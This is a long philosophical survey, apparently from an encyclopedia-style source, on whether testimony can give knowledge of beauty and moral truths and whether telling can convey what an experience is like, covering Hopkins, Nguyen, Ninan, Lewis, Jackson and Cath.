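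How much a teacher can pass on depends on what understanding is, and recent work has moved away from treating it mainly as a skill in giving explanations. In *Moral understanding*, Belkoniene (2024) argues against Hills that the grasp involved is a kind of knowledge grounded in moral appreciation, and connects that appreciation with virtue and feeling. In *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, Hills (2024) considers whether moral understanding is a kind of perception. She finds the idea promising because it seems to capture what is distinctively valuable about understanding, but she has reservations. Either view would account better for Ursula, who sees what to do and cannot say why. Both also bring moral understanding closer to the appreciation that Gorodeisky and Marcus say a film's admirers have and people who have only heard it praised lack.

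All these accounts focus on what the person who defers lacks. Dishaw argues in *Solidarity and the Work of Moral Understanding* that moral understanding is just as important in relationships between people, especially in solidarity. Peter is right to take the women's word about which men are sexist, and they may be glad that he does. But as long as he cannot recognize the sexism himself, they have to point it out to him every time.

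## Whether the limit falls on having knowledge, using it or asserting it

Many people who accept that Peter should trust the women still feel that something is wrong when Eleanor gives up meat on her friend's word alone. If her friend's word can give her knowledge, the problem may be how she uses that knowledge. Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, introduced the distinction between the unavailability view, on which the hearer cannot gain knowledge from testimony, and the unusability view, on which she can gain it but is not permitted to rely on it.

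### Knowledge within reach but off limits

Hopkins thinks unusability is the more promising form of pessimism. One reason is that the usual arguments for unavailability, that there are no aesthetic truths or that judges are unreliable, also undermine first-hand judgement. He had reached a similar conclusion about ethics in 2007, after rejecting five explanations of why moral testimony might fail to give knowledge.

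His more direct argument is that good enough evidence must be able to give knowledge of beauty, if such knowledge is possible. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new films are beautiful, and that the friend who praised the film at the local cinema praises 19 of these 20 and only one of the other 80. Then 19 of every 20 films she praises are beautiful. If the man she told has learned this from long experience, he can infer that the new film very probably is too. The inference depends on how common beautiful films are. If only one film in 100 were beautiful, most of the films praised by a friend who was just as good at telling them apart would not be beautiful. But the numbers could be favourable, and anyone who thinks induction can give knowledge should accept that it could do so here. A pessimist who still objects to the man's belief must appeal to a norm unrelated to whether he knows.

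A defender of unavailability can reply that testimony does not usually work like this. People who ask a stranger for the time don't assess her track record, and on the anti-reductionist view her knowledge passes to them anyway. Perhaps a verdict on beauty can serve as evidence but cannot be transmitted in this way. Hopkins himself argued for something like this view in 2000. He now objects that it gives the pessimist little to complain about, since a hearer with a good enough argument from the speaker's record could still properly believe the verdict. He also doubts that people who feel uneasy about aesthetic testimony are responding to such a technical distinction. The unusability view explains more simply why people disagree about these cases. On this view, optimists notice that the friend's word is good evidence, while pessimists notice that the man ought not to rely on it. But this explanation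 assumes that the pessimists' unease reflects a real norm of belief, when it might come instead from the way people expect each other to talk about films.

### Can a norm forbid believing what one could know?

Only considerations that bear on truth and knowledge seem relevant to what someone should believe, so it is hard to see how any other norm could govern belief. Tact, for example, may be a reason not to tell a cook that the soup is bland, but it is no reason to believe that the soup is flavourful. Hopkins replies that a norm of use only requires people to refrain from believing something that the evidence supports, and never requires them to believe something for the sake of tact or comfort.

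Hopkins also thinks that experts already follow such norms. Suppose a colleague tells a historian that a famous letter is a forgery, and she considers him a better historian than herself. She may think his word offers her knowledge and still not adopt his view until she has worked through the evidence. Hopkins accepts that this practice serves knowledge in the end, because colleagues who insist on checking each other's arguments expose hidden mistakes. But he points out that the historian can feel bound to check even when she has no real doubt that her colleague knows. She also isn't necessarily holding herself to a higher standard of evidence, since she may expect her own work to leave her no better justified than his word would.

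According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKinnon and others have questioned whether such examples involve non-epistemic norms of belief. The historian might instead believe her colleague, bet that he is right and warn a museum not to buy the letter, while still thinking it her job to examine the evidence. She would then be following a norm about when to stop investigating, not about what to believe. If experts behave this way, the comparison suggests that the man may believe his friend about the film as long as he doesn't treat her verdict as final.

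Hopkins considers two norms that might forbid relying on aesthetic testimony, but endorses neither. One is the acquaintance principle, which he now reads as a rule about using knowledge. The other, which he calls the Requirement, says that a person has a right to an aesthetic belief only if she grasps the aesthetic grounds for it. To have the right to believe that a pot is beautiful, for example, she must know which of its features make it beautiful and have some sense of how they do so. The man does not meet the Requirement by relying on his friend's good record, because that record is a reason to believe that the film is beautiful but does not make it beautiful.

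If there were sound rules of taste, someone might satisfy the Requirement without satisfying the acquaintance principle. For example, if every pot with certain proportions were beautiful because of them, she could work out from a pot's measurements that it was beautiful, and understand why, without seeing it. Philosophers have usually assumed that anyone who defends the acquaintance principle must deny that such rules exist. Hopkins points out that this is unnecessary if the principle is a norm of use, since it could forbid people to rely on the rules even if they were true. In ethics, only a version of the Requirement is plausible, and it comes close to requiring the moral understanding that Eleanor lacks.

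Either norm must leave room for ordinary recommendations. Hopkins thinks that the norm lapses for someone choosing a film, as it does for someone judging a lost performance. The person choosing cannot first watch everything that is showing, and picking at random is risky, so he may take a friend's word. Once he has seen the film, the norm applies again. If he is still unsure whether it was any good, Hopkins thinks that his friend's opinion should no longer count at all, even as a tie-breaker, and that optimists cannot explain why good evidence should suddenly stop counting.

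Not everyone will share this reaction. As Laetz observed, people with mixed feelings about a work often ask others what they think, and it seems natural for the man to tell himself that the film was probably better than he could see that evening. It is also not obvious that the norm must lapse before he goes. He can choose the film because it is likely to be good, without believing outright that it is, just as he might take an umbrella without believing that it will rain.

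### What a borrowed verdict cannot support

Daniel Whiting approaches the question from the other end. He asks what a second-hand belief about beauty could be a reason for, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Someone who has seen that a painting is magnificent can reasonably admire it on that basis.
2. Someone who believes that it is magnificent only because a friend said so cannot.
3. The best explanation of this difference is that the second-hand belief is not rational.
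4. Knowledge requires rational belief, so the friend's word does not give knowledge that the painting is magnificent.

This argument for unavailability does not depend on the friend being unreliable. Its weak point is the third step, because a rational belief need not support every attitude that suits its subject. Someone who learns from a good judge that a joke is hilarious may reasonably believe it, but she has nothing to laugh at until she hears it. The same is true of resentment in Fletcher's example of the cousin who did something immoral.

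Errol Lord explains the failure of admiration without denying that the hearer knows. In his view, the fact that a painting is magnificent can give people many reasons, including reasons to admire it, but a person who defers gains only some of them. To gain the rest, she must be acquainted with the painting's particular way of being magnificent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lord thinks this acquaintance is with a highly specific aesthetic quality and not strictly with the object, so a good reproduction may provide it. He regards deference as less than ideal but permissible, and particularly useful to beginners. The encyclopedia compares the worry that deference doesn't develop a person's own abilities to the worry about giving a child a calculator, which supplies the answer to a sum but not the skill to do the next one.

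Gorodeisky and Marcus also allow second-hand knowledge but regard it as parasitic on the primary kind, which consists in appreciation. On their view, a borrowed belief gives the hearer no basis for admiration because he would need the admiration to have the primary knowledge. Both this view and Lord's are consistent with Whiting's first two steps but avoid his conclusion. Both also allow the man to believe his friend, so neither includes the prohibition that a strict unusability view requires.

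### Why anyone would follow such a norm

Hopkins admits that he cannot say where an aesthetic norm of use would get its authority. Ethics at least offers a starting point. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that moral norms bind people only if they can understand them as laws they give themselves. T. M. Scanlon thinks that morality is essentially about being able to justify one's demands to others. Both ideas suggest why a person ought to grasp the reasons behind her moral views, but neither transfers easily to films. If the aesthetic norm is just a habit with no further purpose, an optimist can fairly ask why anyone should follow it.

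Jerrold Levinson and Nick Riggle have looked for the norm's purpose in the value of having one's own taste. They worry that someone who defers to critics may give up the attachments that form his aesthetic personality. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people's tastes change all the time, and few would want to keep the tastes they had as children.

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes experiencing a work for oneself from judging it for oneself. Brandon, an imaginary museum visitor, looks only at the paintings his audio guide recommends and only at the details it mentions. He accepts the guide's verdict once he can see for himself the qualities it describes. He always meets the acquaintance principle, yet his aesthetic life seems poor. Kate watches many films and thinks hard about them, but she calls *Justice League* boring without having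 seen it, because of what she knows about similar films. Nguyen would not accept her verdict on that film, but thinks her aesthetic life is going much better than Brandon's. Brandon lacks autonomy because he never decides where to look or what to make of what he sees.

Nguyen says that in science and medicine we ask only for indirect autonomy. A patient may take pills on her doctor's word as long as she has her own reasons to trust the doctor. In appreciating art we ask for direct autonomy, which means reaching the verdict without anyone's testimony. Nguyen explains the difference by the purpose of each practice. Patients mainly want correct answers. People who look at paintings also try to reach correct judgements, but they chiefly value looking, comparing and interpreting.

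Nguyen compares this to playing a game. Some people play to win, or for what winning brings, such as money. Others, in what Nguyen calls striving play, try to win for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen and his spouse try hard to win at board games, but they avoid reading strategy guides on their own, because the games would be dull if one of them became much better than the other. Striving players still need the goal. Climbers who did not care about reaching the top would have no reason to study the rock, and people who did not care whether their judgements were correct would have no reason to go back to a painting and look for details they had missed. But if climbers could pull themselves up by the rope, they would make much the same movements on every cliff. Someone who settles a question about art by deferring to an expert similarly skips the struggle, like a marathon runner who takes a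 taxi to the finish line.

The comparison also suggests a solution to the conflict between Autonomy and Doubt in Kant's example of the young poet. If a musical friend insists that an album you found dull is subtle and original, you have a reason to listen again, but you shouldn't just adopt her opinion. Nguyen thinks we have both norms because each encourages engagement. Doubt sends people back to the work, and Autonomy stops them from settling the question without it. He also uses the comparison to explain why the greatest works seem inexhaustible. If correct verdicts were all that mattered, we should prefer works that were easy to understand.

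Nguyen's *Art as a Shelter from Science* states that the norm against deference is a contingent feature of our social practice, and that people could form aesthetic judgements from testimony if they chose. Nguyen thus gives the unusability view a motive for its norm, but also limits the norm to people taking part in the practice, just as the rules of a marathon apply only to people running it. Nguyen accepts that an art historian tracing the spread of a style may sometimes need to defer to colleagues about which paintings are graceful. The same should go for someone who wants a beautiful print for a hospital waiting room and has no time to look for one herself.

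It is less clear that believing a verdict spoils the activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who defers has the same opportunities to engage with a work as one who suspends judgement. Nguyen compares deferring to turning to the last page of a mystery novel, but someone who learns only that a film is beautiful is more like a reader who learns that the mystery is good and still has to find out why. The verdict might even make the viewer more patient with a slow opening. Nguyen's argument best supports a norm against letting the verdict replace one's own attention, which is weaker than a norm against believing it.

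The comparison with games may also understate how much people care about being right. Someone who spends an evening arguing that a film is profound, and realises the next morning that it was pretentious, seems to have lost more than a player who narrowly loses an enjoyable game. Hurka (2022), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, notes that Nguyen has also likened games to art, arguing that much of the value of playing games is aesthetic. If so, games and art may have much in common without sharing an attitude to success.

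### "The soup is delicious, but I haven't tried it"

In Jim Jarmusch's film *Stranger Than Paradise*, a character calls Cleveland a beautiful city with a big, beautiful lake, then admits that he has never been there. *The acquaintance inference* (Korotkova and Anand, 2021) uses the scene to introduce a puzzle in linguistics. Listeners normally infer that someone who calls a city beautiful or a soup delicious has been there or tried it, but they don't infer this when someone says that the city has a lake or that the soup contains cardamom. "The soup is delicious, but I haven't tried it" therefore sounds wrong, though it is not an obvious contradiction.

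When a speaker praises a soup, the suggestion that she has tried it seems to differ from ordinary cases in which people suggest more than they say. For example, someone who tells a stranded driver that there is a petrol station around the corner suggests that it is open. Ninan (2014), in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, observes that this suggestion disappears under negation, since "there is no petrol station around the corner" does not suggest that one is open. But "the lobster rolls are not tasty" suggests just as strongly as "the lobster rolls are tasty" that the speaker has eaten them. Speakers can also usually cancel ordinary suggestions. They can say that Jill has four cars and add that she may have more, but adding "I haven't tried it" to praise of a soup only makes the oddness more obvious.

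Yet some words remove the implication. People who have not tried the soup can say that it must be delicious, that it might be, or that apparently it is. They can also say "if the soup is delicious, Bina will be pleased", or "I believe it's delicious, but I haven't tried it yet". Sometimes the implication shifts to another person. Someone who reports that Sue is enjoying Sardinia and that the seafood is delicious suggests that Sue has eaten it. A cat owner can likewise call a cat food tasty without having tried it, because the remark is about the cat's tastes.

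In 2014 Ninan explained the pattern with two principles. The first is that people should assert only what they know. The second, a version of the acquaintance principle, is that a person normally knows whether something is delicious only if she has tasted it. A listener who assumes the speaker knows what she is talking about can therefore infer that she has tasted the soup. The explanation also applies to "The soup is not delicious", because knowing that requires tasting it too. It accounts for "might" as well, since a person can say the soup might be delicious without knowing that it is.

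Ninan (2024), in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, gives reasons to reject this explanation, which would make the way people talk evidence for unavailability. Someone who says that nothing on a dessert table is delicious implies that she has tasted everything on it. The acquaintance principle does not predict this, because it concerns only what it takes to know whether a particular thing is delicious. With the obvious extra principle added, it predicts only that there is nothing on the table that she knows to be delicious, which would be true even if she had tasted nothing.

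In *Acquaintance inferences and the grammar of directness*, Anand and Korotkova (2017) study "obviators", the expressions that lift the requirement. They later traced the requirement to the meaning of words like "delicious". On their account, "the soup is delicious" presupposes that the speaker's direct evidence settles the matter, much as "Sue stopped smoking" presupposes that Sue used to smoke. The implication remains under negation, as presuppositions do. Presuppositions normally remain under "might" as well, but this one does not, so they add that words such as "might" and "must" remove the requirement for direct evidence.

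Ninan (2020), in *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste*, also adopted a presupposition view, but later gave it up. One difficulty is that people who have not tried the soup can say that either it is delicious or it isn't. If the presupposition fails, neither half of that sentence is true or false, and it is hard to see how the whole could be true. Another difficulty arises when a guest has not tried the crème caramel but believes, from what everyone says, that it is delicious. On the presupposition view, he does not believe what he would express by saying "the crème caramel is delicious". Ninan concludes that a speaker must have tasted the thing to assert the sentence properly, but not for the sentence to be true.

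In *The Acquaintance Inference as Scalar Exhaustification*, Kendrick also explains the inference by the sentence's meaning, but argues that the sentence entails that the speaker is acquainted with the thing. The inference comes from an obligatory strengthening of the sentence, similar to the way people hear "some guests left" as "some but not all guests left". If a plain "the soup is delicious" partly means that the speaker has tried the soup, someone who has not tried it cannot truthfully say the sentence. She would need other words to say how good the soup is, but that would not show that she cannot know it.

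Expressivists offer a different explanation. Franzén (2018) argues in *Aesthetic Evaluation and First-Hand Experience* that people who make aesthetic assertions express states of feeling. Someone who calls the soup delicious expresses her liking for its taste, and she cannot like a taste she has never experienced. The difficulty is explaining why the same words express no such liking after "if" or "might".

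Ninan now defends an expressivist theory that deals with this. Imagine a guest at a table with three desserts. She has tried the crème caramel and liked it, tried the sponge cake and disliked it, and not tried the apple tart. There are two ways to complete her record, one on which she likes the tart and one on which she doesn't. Ninan proposes that she may assert a sentence about taste only if it holds on every way of completing her record:

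- "The crème caramel is delicious" holds on both, so she may say it.
- "The tart is delicious" fails on one and "the tart is not delicious" fails on the other, so she may say neither.
- "Either the tart is delicious or it isn't" holds on both, so she may say it.
- "Exactly one of these desserts is delicious" fails if she likes the tart, so she has to try the tart before she can say it.

The same rule applies with n untried desserts, where there are 2ⁿ ways to complete the record. Words such as "might" and "believe" replace the record of what she has tasted with the tastes she is disposed to have, including for things she has never tried. On one version of the theory, the plain sentence is true if she is disposed to like the tart. She could then have a true belief based on a friend's word and still be unable to assert it properly.

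Ninan's theory covers the examples better than its rivals, and it puts no limit on what people can learn from testimony. There is also a simpler reason not to infer such a limit from the way people talk. Ninan notes that "the soup tastes like it contains saffron" also implies that the speaker has tasted the soup, although it is not a value judgement. Surely a guest can know from the cook that the soup tastes of saffron, even if he would mislead people by saying so as though he had tried it. In this case, the assertion is improper even though he has the knowledge. With moral claims, nobody who hears that torture is wrong infers that the speaker has seen any, yet pure deference on moral questions still strikes many people as odd. So the acquaintance inference cannot explain the unease about Eleanor.

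Jon Robson argues that the usual reactions to aesthetic testimony concern norms of assertion, not norms of belief. It sounds odd for someone who has only heard a film praised to say "it's great", but not to say "according to a friend of mine, it's great". Robson thinks the first remark misleads listeners about the source of the speaker's opinion. This explanation of how the remark implies first-hand experience faces Ninan's objections about negation and cancellation. But Robson's separation of belief from assertion does not depend on the explanation, because an expressivist or a presupposition theorist can make the same separation. Jennifer Lackey similarly holds that in some cases, not only in aesthetics, a person may properly believe something second-hand but should not flatly assert it.

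Hopkins objects that a limit on assertion alone is too weak to count as pessimism, and that some of the pessimist's reactions are about belief. The second point may be right, as when Evelyn becomes quite certain, on an editor's word, that *Citizen Kane* is great. But "I believe it's delicious, but I haven't tried it yet" is an ordinary thing to say, which is hard to explain if people recognise a general norm against beliefs formed without first-hand experience. People may hold beliefs about beauty to a stricter standard than beliefs about food, but to show this, a pessimist would need cases in which the hearer keeps his opinion to himself and still seems to have done something wrong.

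| View | Can the hearer know the verdict? | Can he act on it? | Can he assert it flatly? | What does he still lack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailability (Whiting) | No | Only as on a likely guess | No | A rational basis for belief or admiration |
| Unusability (Hopkins) | Knowledge is within reach, but he should not use it | Yes, where the norm lapses, as in choosing a film | No | First-hand experience, or a grasp of the grounds |
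| Incomplete reasons (Lord) | Yes | Yes | The view does not settle this | The reasons for admiration that acquaintance gives |
| Engagement (Nguyen) | Yes | Yes, in choosing what to see | Not as his own judgement | The activity of judging for himself |
| Limit on assertion only (Robson) | Yes | Yes | No, but he can say "apparently" | The experience that a flat assertion implies |
| Expressed attitude (Ninan) | He can believe it truly; the theory sets no limit on knowledge | Yes | No | A liking based on experience |

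## Whether telling can convey what an experience is like

A guest who has never tasted saffron can learn from the cook that the soup tastes of it, but he still won't know what the soup tastes like. Nobody thinks a norm forbids him to believe what the cook told him, repeat it or order something else because of it. But he seems to lack a piece of knowledge that nothing the cook said could have given him.

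The American philosopher David Lewis, in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), accepted this in a strong form. In his view, even the most thorough lessons cannot teach people what a new experience is like. He had already used the example of Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread, in the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983). Someone who has not tasted Vegemite does not know what it is like to taste it, and information about yeast, tongues and brains will not help. The argument against testimony runs roughly as follows:

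1. In normal circumstances, a person knows what an experience is like only if she has had it.
2. Being told about an experience does not give her the experience.
3. So, in normal circumstances, nobody can learn what a new experience is like by being told about it.

The words "in normal circumstances" are there because Lewis thought magic or future neuroscience might leave the same traces in a person's brain as tasting Vegemite does. That person would then know what Vegemite tastes like without having tasted it. So Lewis thought experience was the only way to learn what something is like at present, but not that it was strictly necessary.

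Frank Jackson's story of Mary, from the 1980s, is the best-known support for the claim that people must have had an experience to know what it is like. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact, including those about colour vision, from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what that is like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. The story also bears on testimony, because nobody can object that Mary was taught too little. But Mary is unusual in never having seen any colour, whereas most people who ask what an experience is like have had others that resemble it.

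People often act as if they can tell others what an experience is like. Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for the politicians who might send them. *What It Feels Like*, a 2003 collection, contains 148 first-person reports of experiences such as giving birth and being bitten by a shark. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, asks what the point of such books is if their readers can never gain the knowledge the writers are trying to share. L. A. Paul, who has written about experiences that change people's lives, seems to think the books teach something else, but finds it hard to say what.

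In a later book, *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), Cath adds that people sometimes have a duty to learn about each other's experiences. If a woman has a disability that affects much of her life, her partner ought to try to find out what living with it is like for her, as well as listening sympathetically. It would be odd for him to have this duty if he could learn nothing about her experience.

### A fact, an ability or acquaintance

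Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains when she sees red, and so about why telling her was not enough. If she learns a fact, as Jackson thought, it is puzzling that telling her failed, because people normally pass on facts by testimony. The most likely explanation is that she could not have understood the fact while she was in the room. Someone tasting saffron can think "saffron tastes like *this*" and say so, but a hearer who has never tasted it does not know what "this" refers to. Tanner and Todd made a similar claim about beauty. Budd replied that a general grasp of beauty, gained from other beautiful things, is enough, but Mary has no such general grasp of colour.

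A variation on the story supports this explanation. Suppose that Mary first enters a room with unlabelled patches of colour on the walls and no objects she could identify. *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts* uses a room of this kind, adapted from Martine Nida-Rümelin, to argue that Mary could know what puce looks like without knowing that it is puce. She has also seen red, but does not know which patch it is. If a visitor tells her that red is the patch on the left, she learns from him what it is like to see something red. So testimony can complete this sort of knowledge for a hearer who has already had the experience.

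Lewis denied that Mary learns a special kind of fact. He thought that knowing what an experience is like consists in being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. In 1983 he also included being able to predict one's own behaviour, such as whether one would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Laurence Nemirow had earlier proposed a similar view that mentioned only the ability to imagine. Lewis compared people to a machine with two parts. One part stores and reasons about the information people give it. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses it to recognise the pattern later. The machine could store a full description of a pattern and still have no template for it. When it encountered the pattern, it would gain the ability to recognise it but no new information.

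Lewis used "information" to mean something that rules out possibilities. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, suggests that most readers therefore misunderstand him when they take him to deny that knowing what an experience is like involves any knowledge that something is so. On Lewis's view, the description of Vegemite fails because abilities usually take exposure or practice, as swimming does, and not because the description leaves out some fact.

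Earl Conee argued that these abilities are not needed to know what an experience is like. He imagined a Mary with no visual imagination, who knows what it is like to see red when she looks at a ripe tomato, although she can't picture the colour with her eyes shut. Conee concluded that she needs only to have the experience and notice it, which he called acquaintance. Nemirow replied that a Mary without imagination may also lack this knowledge. Conee's description is convincing while Mary is looking at the tomato, but less so a week later if she can neither picture red nor recognise it. Cath suggests a compromise in which knowing what an experience is like depends on acquaintance during the experience and on abilities afterwards.

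If knowing what an experience is like just means noticing one's own experience, then telling trivially cannot provide it, just as hearing about a concert is not attending it. Lewis's view that the knowledge is an ability leaves testimony more room, because an ability can come from an unusual source. In one of Cath's examples, a usually reliable person tells Mary that a cupboard in her room holds thousands of envelopes with red paper inside. All but one contain green paper, but she happens to open the one with red. Her belief that this is what red looks like is true by luck, as was Wilma's belief that Barney was at a conference. Wilma's belief was not knowledge for that reason, yet Mary does seem to know what it is like to see red, and could now pick out a tube of red paint. If it doesn't matter how she got the ability, a person who could imagine Vegemite accurately after hearing a good description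 would also know what it tastes like. Whether any description is good enough would then depend on what people are able to imagine.

### What people mean by "knowing what it is like"

Suppose a woman with a bad tooth tells her brother that the pain is sharp and throbbing. If the dentist's receptionist asks him what his sister's pain is like, "sharp and throbbing" is a good answer. But if his sister asks him whether he knows what the pain is like, and he has never had a toothache, he should probably say no.

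Stoljar, in *The Knowledge Argument and Two Interpretations of 'Knowing what it's like'*, argues that sentences about knowing what something is like are ambiguous. "Alice knows where the conference is" can mean that she knows a fact that answers the question "Where is the conference?", for example that it is in Rio. It can also mean that she knows the place itself, as someone who has lived in Rio does. Similarly, "he knows what a toothache is like" can mean that he knows an answer to a question or that he knows the feeling. Other verbs favour one meaning. "Wondering what a toothache is like" means wanting an answer, while "hating what a toothache is like" means hating the feeling.

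Stoljar observes that Mary knows before she leaves her room that seeing red is more like seeing grey than like playing the piano. If any true answer is enough, she already knows what it is like to see red. Knowing one shop in New York that sells Italian newspapers is enough to know where to buy one there, but someone who knows only that *Revolver* is good does not know which Beatles albums are good. Linguists and philosophers still disagree about when knowing where, which or what requires knowing all the answers. If knowing what an experience is like requires this, then "sharp and throbbing" is only part of what the brother needs to know.

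The ambiguity does not fully explain why he should say no. Cath imagines Mary saying, when she first sees red, that she had always wondered what it was like and now she knows. She had wondered about the answer to a question, so even in the sense of knowing that answer, she seems to have lacked the knowledge until she saw the colour. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* disputes such arguments from grammar and favours views on which she gains something other than knowledge of a proposition.

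Cath explains the stricter demand by pointing to what people want from those who know things. In one example, James knows that a bookshop is on Flinders Street in Melbourne, but he does not know the area and cannot find the shop. A friend who is lost with him might well say, "You don't know where it is." Similarly, a head chef choosing a replacement to cover her holiday wants someone who knows what a dish tastes like with the right amount of salt. Knowing true sentences about salt is not enough, because the replacement has to recognise the taste and imagine how it would change with another ingredient.

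When people say without qualification that someone knows what an experience is like, they usually mean that she knows how it feels. In other contexts, knowing a good description is enough. For example, a reviewer can praise a scholar who has never been to war for her deep knowledge of what it is like to go to war. Cath leaves open whether the requirement to know how the experience feels is part of what the words mean or only something listeners expect. Either way, the brother knows that the pain is sharp and throbbing, and he learned this through testimony in the ordinary way.

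### Gold, silver and bronze

Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has never been to war, has interviewed hundreds of veterans about their experiences. It would be strange to say that she has learned nothing about what war is like, but Marlantes seems to know something that she doesn't. Cath distinguishes three grades of knowledge to allow for both points. In each case, the person knows that going to war feels a certain way:

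- With gold-standard knowledge, her concept of that feeling comes from attending to her own experiences of war.
- With silver-standard knowledge, it comes from attending to other experiences of her own that resemble war in relevant respects.
- With bronze-standard knowledge, she knows the same sort of truth without drawing on her own experience in either way.

Bronze knowledge can be better or worse. A student who has read about soldiers' elation and comradeship as well as their guilt and shame knows more than one who has read only about the guilt and shame.

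Testimony alone can give bronze knowledge but not silver. To show how it can help with silver, Cath borrows an idea from Kendall Walton's work on empathy. In one example, Emily knows that Oscar is exploring a cave. She imagines being in his place, begins to feel panicky and judges that he feels like *this*. She uses her own panic as a sample of his, much as a decorator might hold up a piece of cloth instead of naming its colour.

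Cath applies this to a woman who has worked for years as an ambulance officer. She has dealt with badly injured, traumatised and sometimes violent people, but has never been to war. When she talks to veterans or reads Marlantes, she learns which of her experiences resemble combat and in what respects. She can then recall how those moments felt and use them as samples.

This is closer to what Hills calls propagation than to transmission, because the hearer does part of the work. But the ambulance officer still has to trust the veteran that combat resembles her own memories, since she has no experience of combat to compare them with, whereas a pupil who follows a proof no longer has to take the teacher's word for the theorem.

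The grades depend on where a person's concept came from, so a higher grade does not guarantee a more accurate idea of the experience. Cath later compared two people imagining what it is like to look around a certain room. One has often been there but has severe aphantasia and can form few or no mental images. The other has seen only a photograph but has an excellent visual imagination, and may imagine the room better. Someone who ate Vegemite twice, many years ago, may also now have only a vague idea of what eating it is like. Cath therefore came to prefer grading people by how well they can imagine and recognise an experience, and kept the three metal grades as a rough guide.

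This makes part of the knowledge easier to test. Cath describes an example from the philosopher Andrew Y. Lee. A woman from a black-and-white room spends five minutes a day looking at a hundred labelled chips in different shades of red, then tries to identify the shades without the labels. She does badly on the first day and better as the weeks pass, so it seems natural to say she is gradually learning what it is like to see scarlet.

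The grades also weaken Paul's argument about deciding whether to have a child. Paul holds that people cannot rationally decide this by asking what it would be like for them, because only parents know what being a parent is like, and only those who know can estimate its value. Cath replies that "know" must mean the same thing in both claims. If it means gold-standard knowledge, only parents have it, but people may not need it to make a rough estimate. If a lower grade counts, someone who has looked after younger siblings and talked to many parents may already have some of the knowledge. This is a good answer to the claim that people without children cannot make even a rough estimate, but it does not show that their estimates are accurate. They could be badly wrong if loving one's own child feels very different from being fond of a younger brother.

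### Building a new experience from familiar ones

Hume thought that all simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions, so that nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of a pineapple without tasting one. But in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he described an exception. A man has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone arranges all the others in front of him from darkest to lightest, he will notice a wider gap where the missing shade should be. Hume believed the man could fill the gap from his own imagination, but thought the case too unusual to justify giving up the general rule.

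The man succeeds because he knows the neighbouring shades. Even if they were not laid out in order, a friend could help him by saying that the missing shade lies halfway between two that he remembers. He could then place it on a scale he already had. Mary cannot follow similar instructions for red, because the only scale she has runs from black to white.

Amy Kind calls a more general version of this process imaginative scaffolding. As Cath explains it, people start with experiences they have had and then add, remove or change parts until they reach one they have not had. Kind and Werner have both considered whether some simple sensory experiences have no parts and so cannot be imagined this way. Kind is not sure that any such experiences exist. Hume's example suggests that people may be able to imagine even an experience without parts if they have had others very similar to it.

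Complicated experiences seem easier to piece together in imagination, because they have many parts and people are likely to know some of them already. But Paul writes that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country cannot know what it is like to be a poor woman in Ethiopia, and Kind discusses the common complaint that it is arrogant to think one could find out by reading a novel. Kind prefers to talk about understanding another person's perspective, because understanding comes in degrees. Cath replies that knowing what something is like also comes in degrees, since it makes sense to say that Sherman knows what war is like better than most people do. Someone can claim partial knowledge without claiming to have had the experience. Cath also doubts that two people's lives usually differ as much as seeing and hearing do. The Western man could therefore plausibly learn something about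 what the woman's life is like, but he would still have to find out which parts of his own life are good guides to hers.

### Describing a pain

The woman who told her friend about childbirth might try to help him imagine the pain by starting from one he has had, such as a cramp in his calf. She could tell him to imagine that gripping feeling spread across his lower belly and back, building for half a minute, then fading, and coming back every three minutes for six hours. She could add that the pain was far stronger than any cramp, and that by the end she was frightened but also happy.

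Her description conveys the timing of the contractions best, because he can follow it on a clock. It conveys the location roughly, since he can direct his attention to his own belly but has no womb. It conveys the gripping feeling if his cramp was like her contractions. It may not convey the mix of fear and happiness, because he has felt each but perhaps never both at once while in pain.

He can make several mistakes in imagining her experience. They each learned the word "cramp" from their own bodies, and her cramps may have been a different sort of pain from his. When she says the contractions were far stronger, he has no memory of pain that strong to draw on, so he may imagine an ordinary cramp and merely tell himself that it is terrible. He may also combine the parts wrongly. After six hours, exhaustion and fear may change how each contraction feels, so imagining the first contraction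 with some tiredness added may not tell him what the last was like. Where she has said nothing, he may fill the gaps from his own past, for example by imagining the nausea of food poisoning when she did not feel sick.

The friend could also imagine the wrong person's experience. In *The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness*, Stoljar (2016) argues that sentences about what something is like describe how an event affects someone. In one of Cath's examples, Marama has been caving and knows what it is like for her, but it is very different for Bill, who is claustrophobic. If Marama does not know this about him, she may confidently imagine that his trip was much like hers. The friend may similarly work out how he would react to such a pain and assume the woman felt the same.

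A friend who imagines a woman's labour from what she tells him may not know which parts he has wrong, because a mistaken picture can be just as vivid as an accurate one. He can catch some mistakes by describing what he imagines to her. If he says that she must have felt sick, she can tell him that she didn't. But she can correct only what he manages to put into words, and two quite different feelings might fit everything they say to each other. Someone who has read a description of Gentileschi's *Judith Slaying Holofernes* can look at the painting, and someone else can show Hume's man the missing shade, but the friend cannot compare what he has imagined with her labour, and even she can compare it only with her memory.

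A more vivid presentation can make mistakes about an experience harder to notice. Cath reports the philosopher Helen Ngo's warning about simulations of everyday racism. A white user may come away thinking that the incidents were not racist, or not very bad, because she lacks the knowledge and past experience to understand what they meant. Since the simulation felt real, she may trust her conclusion more than if she had only read about the incidents.

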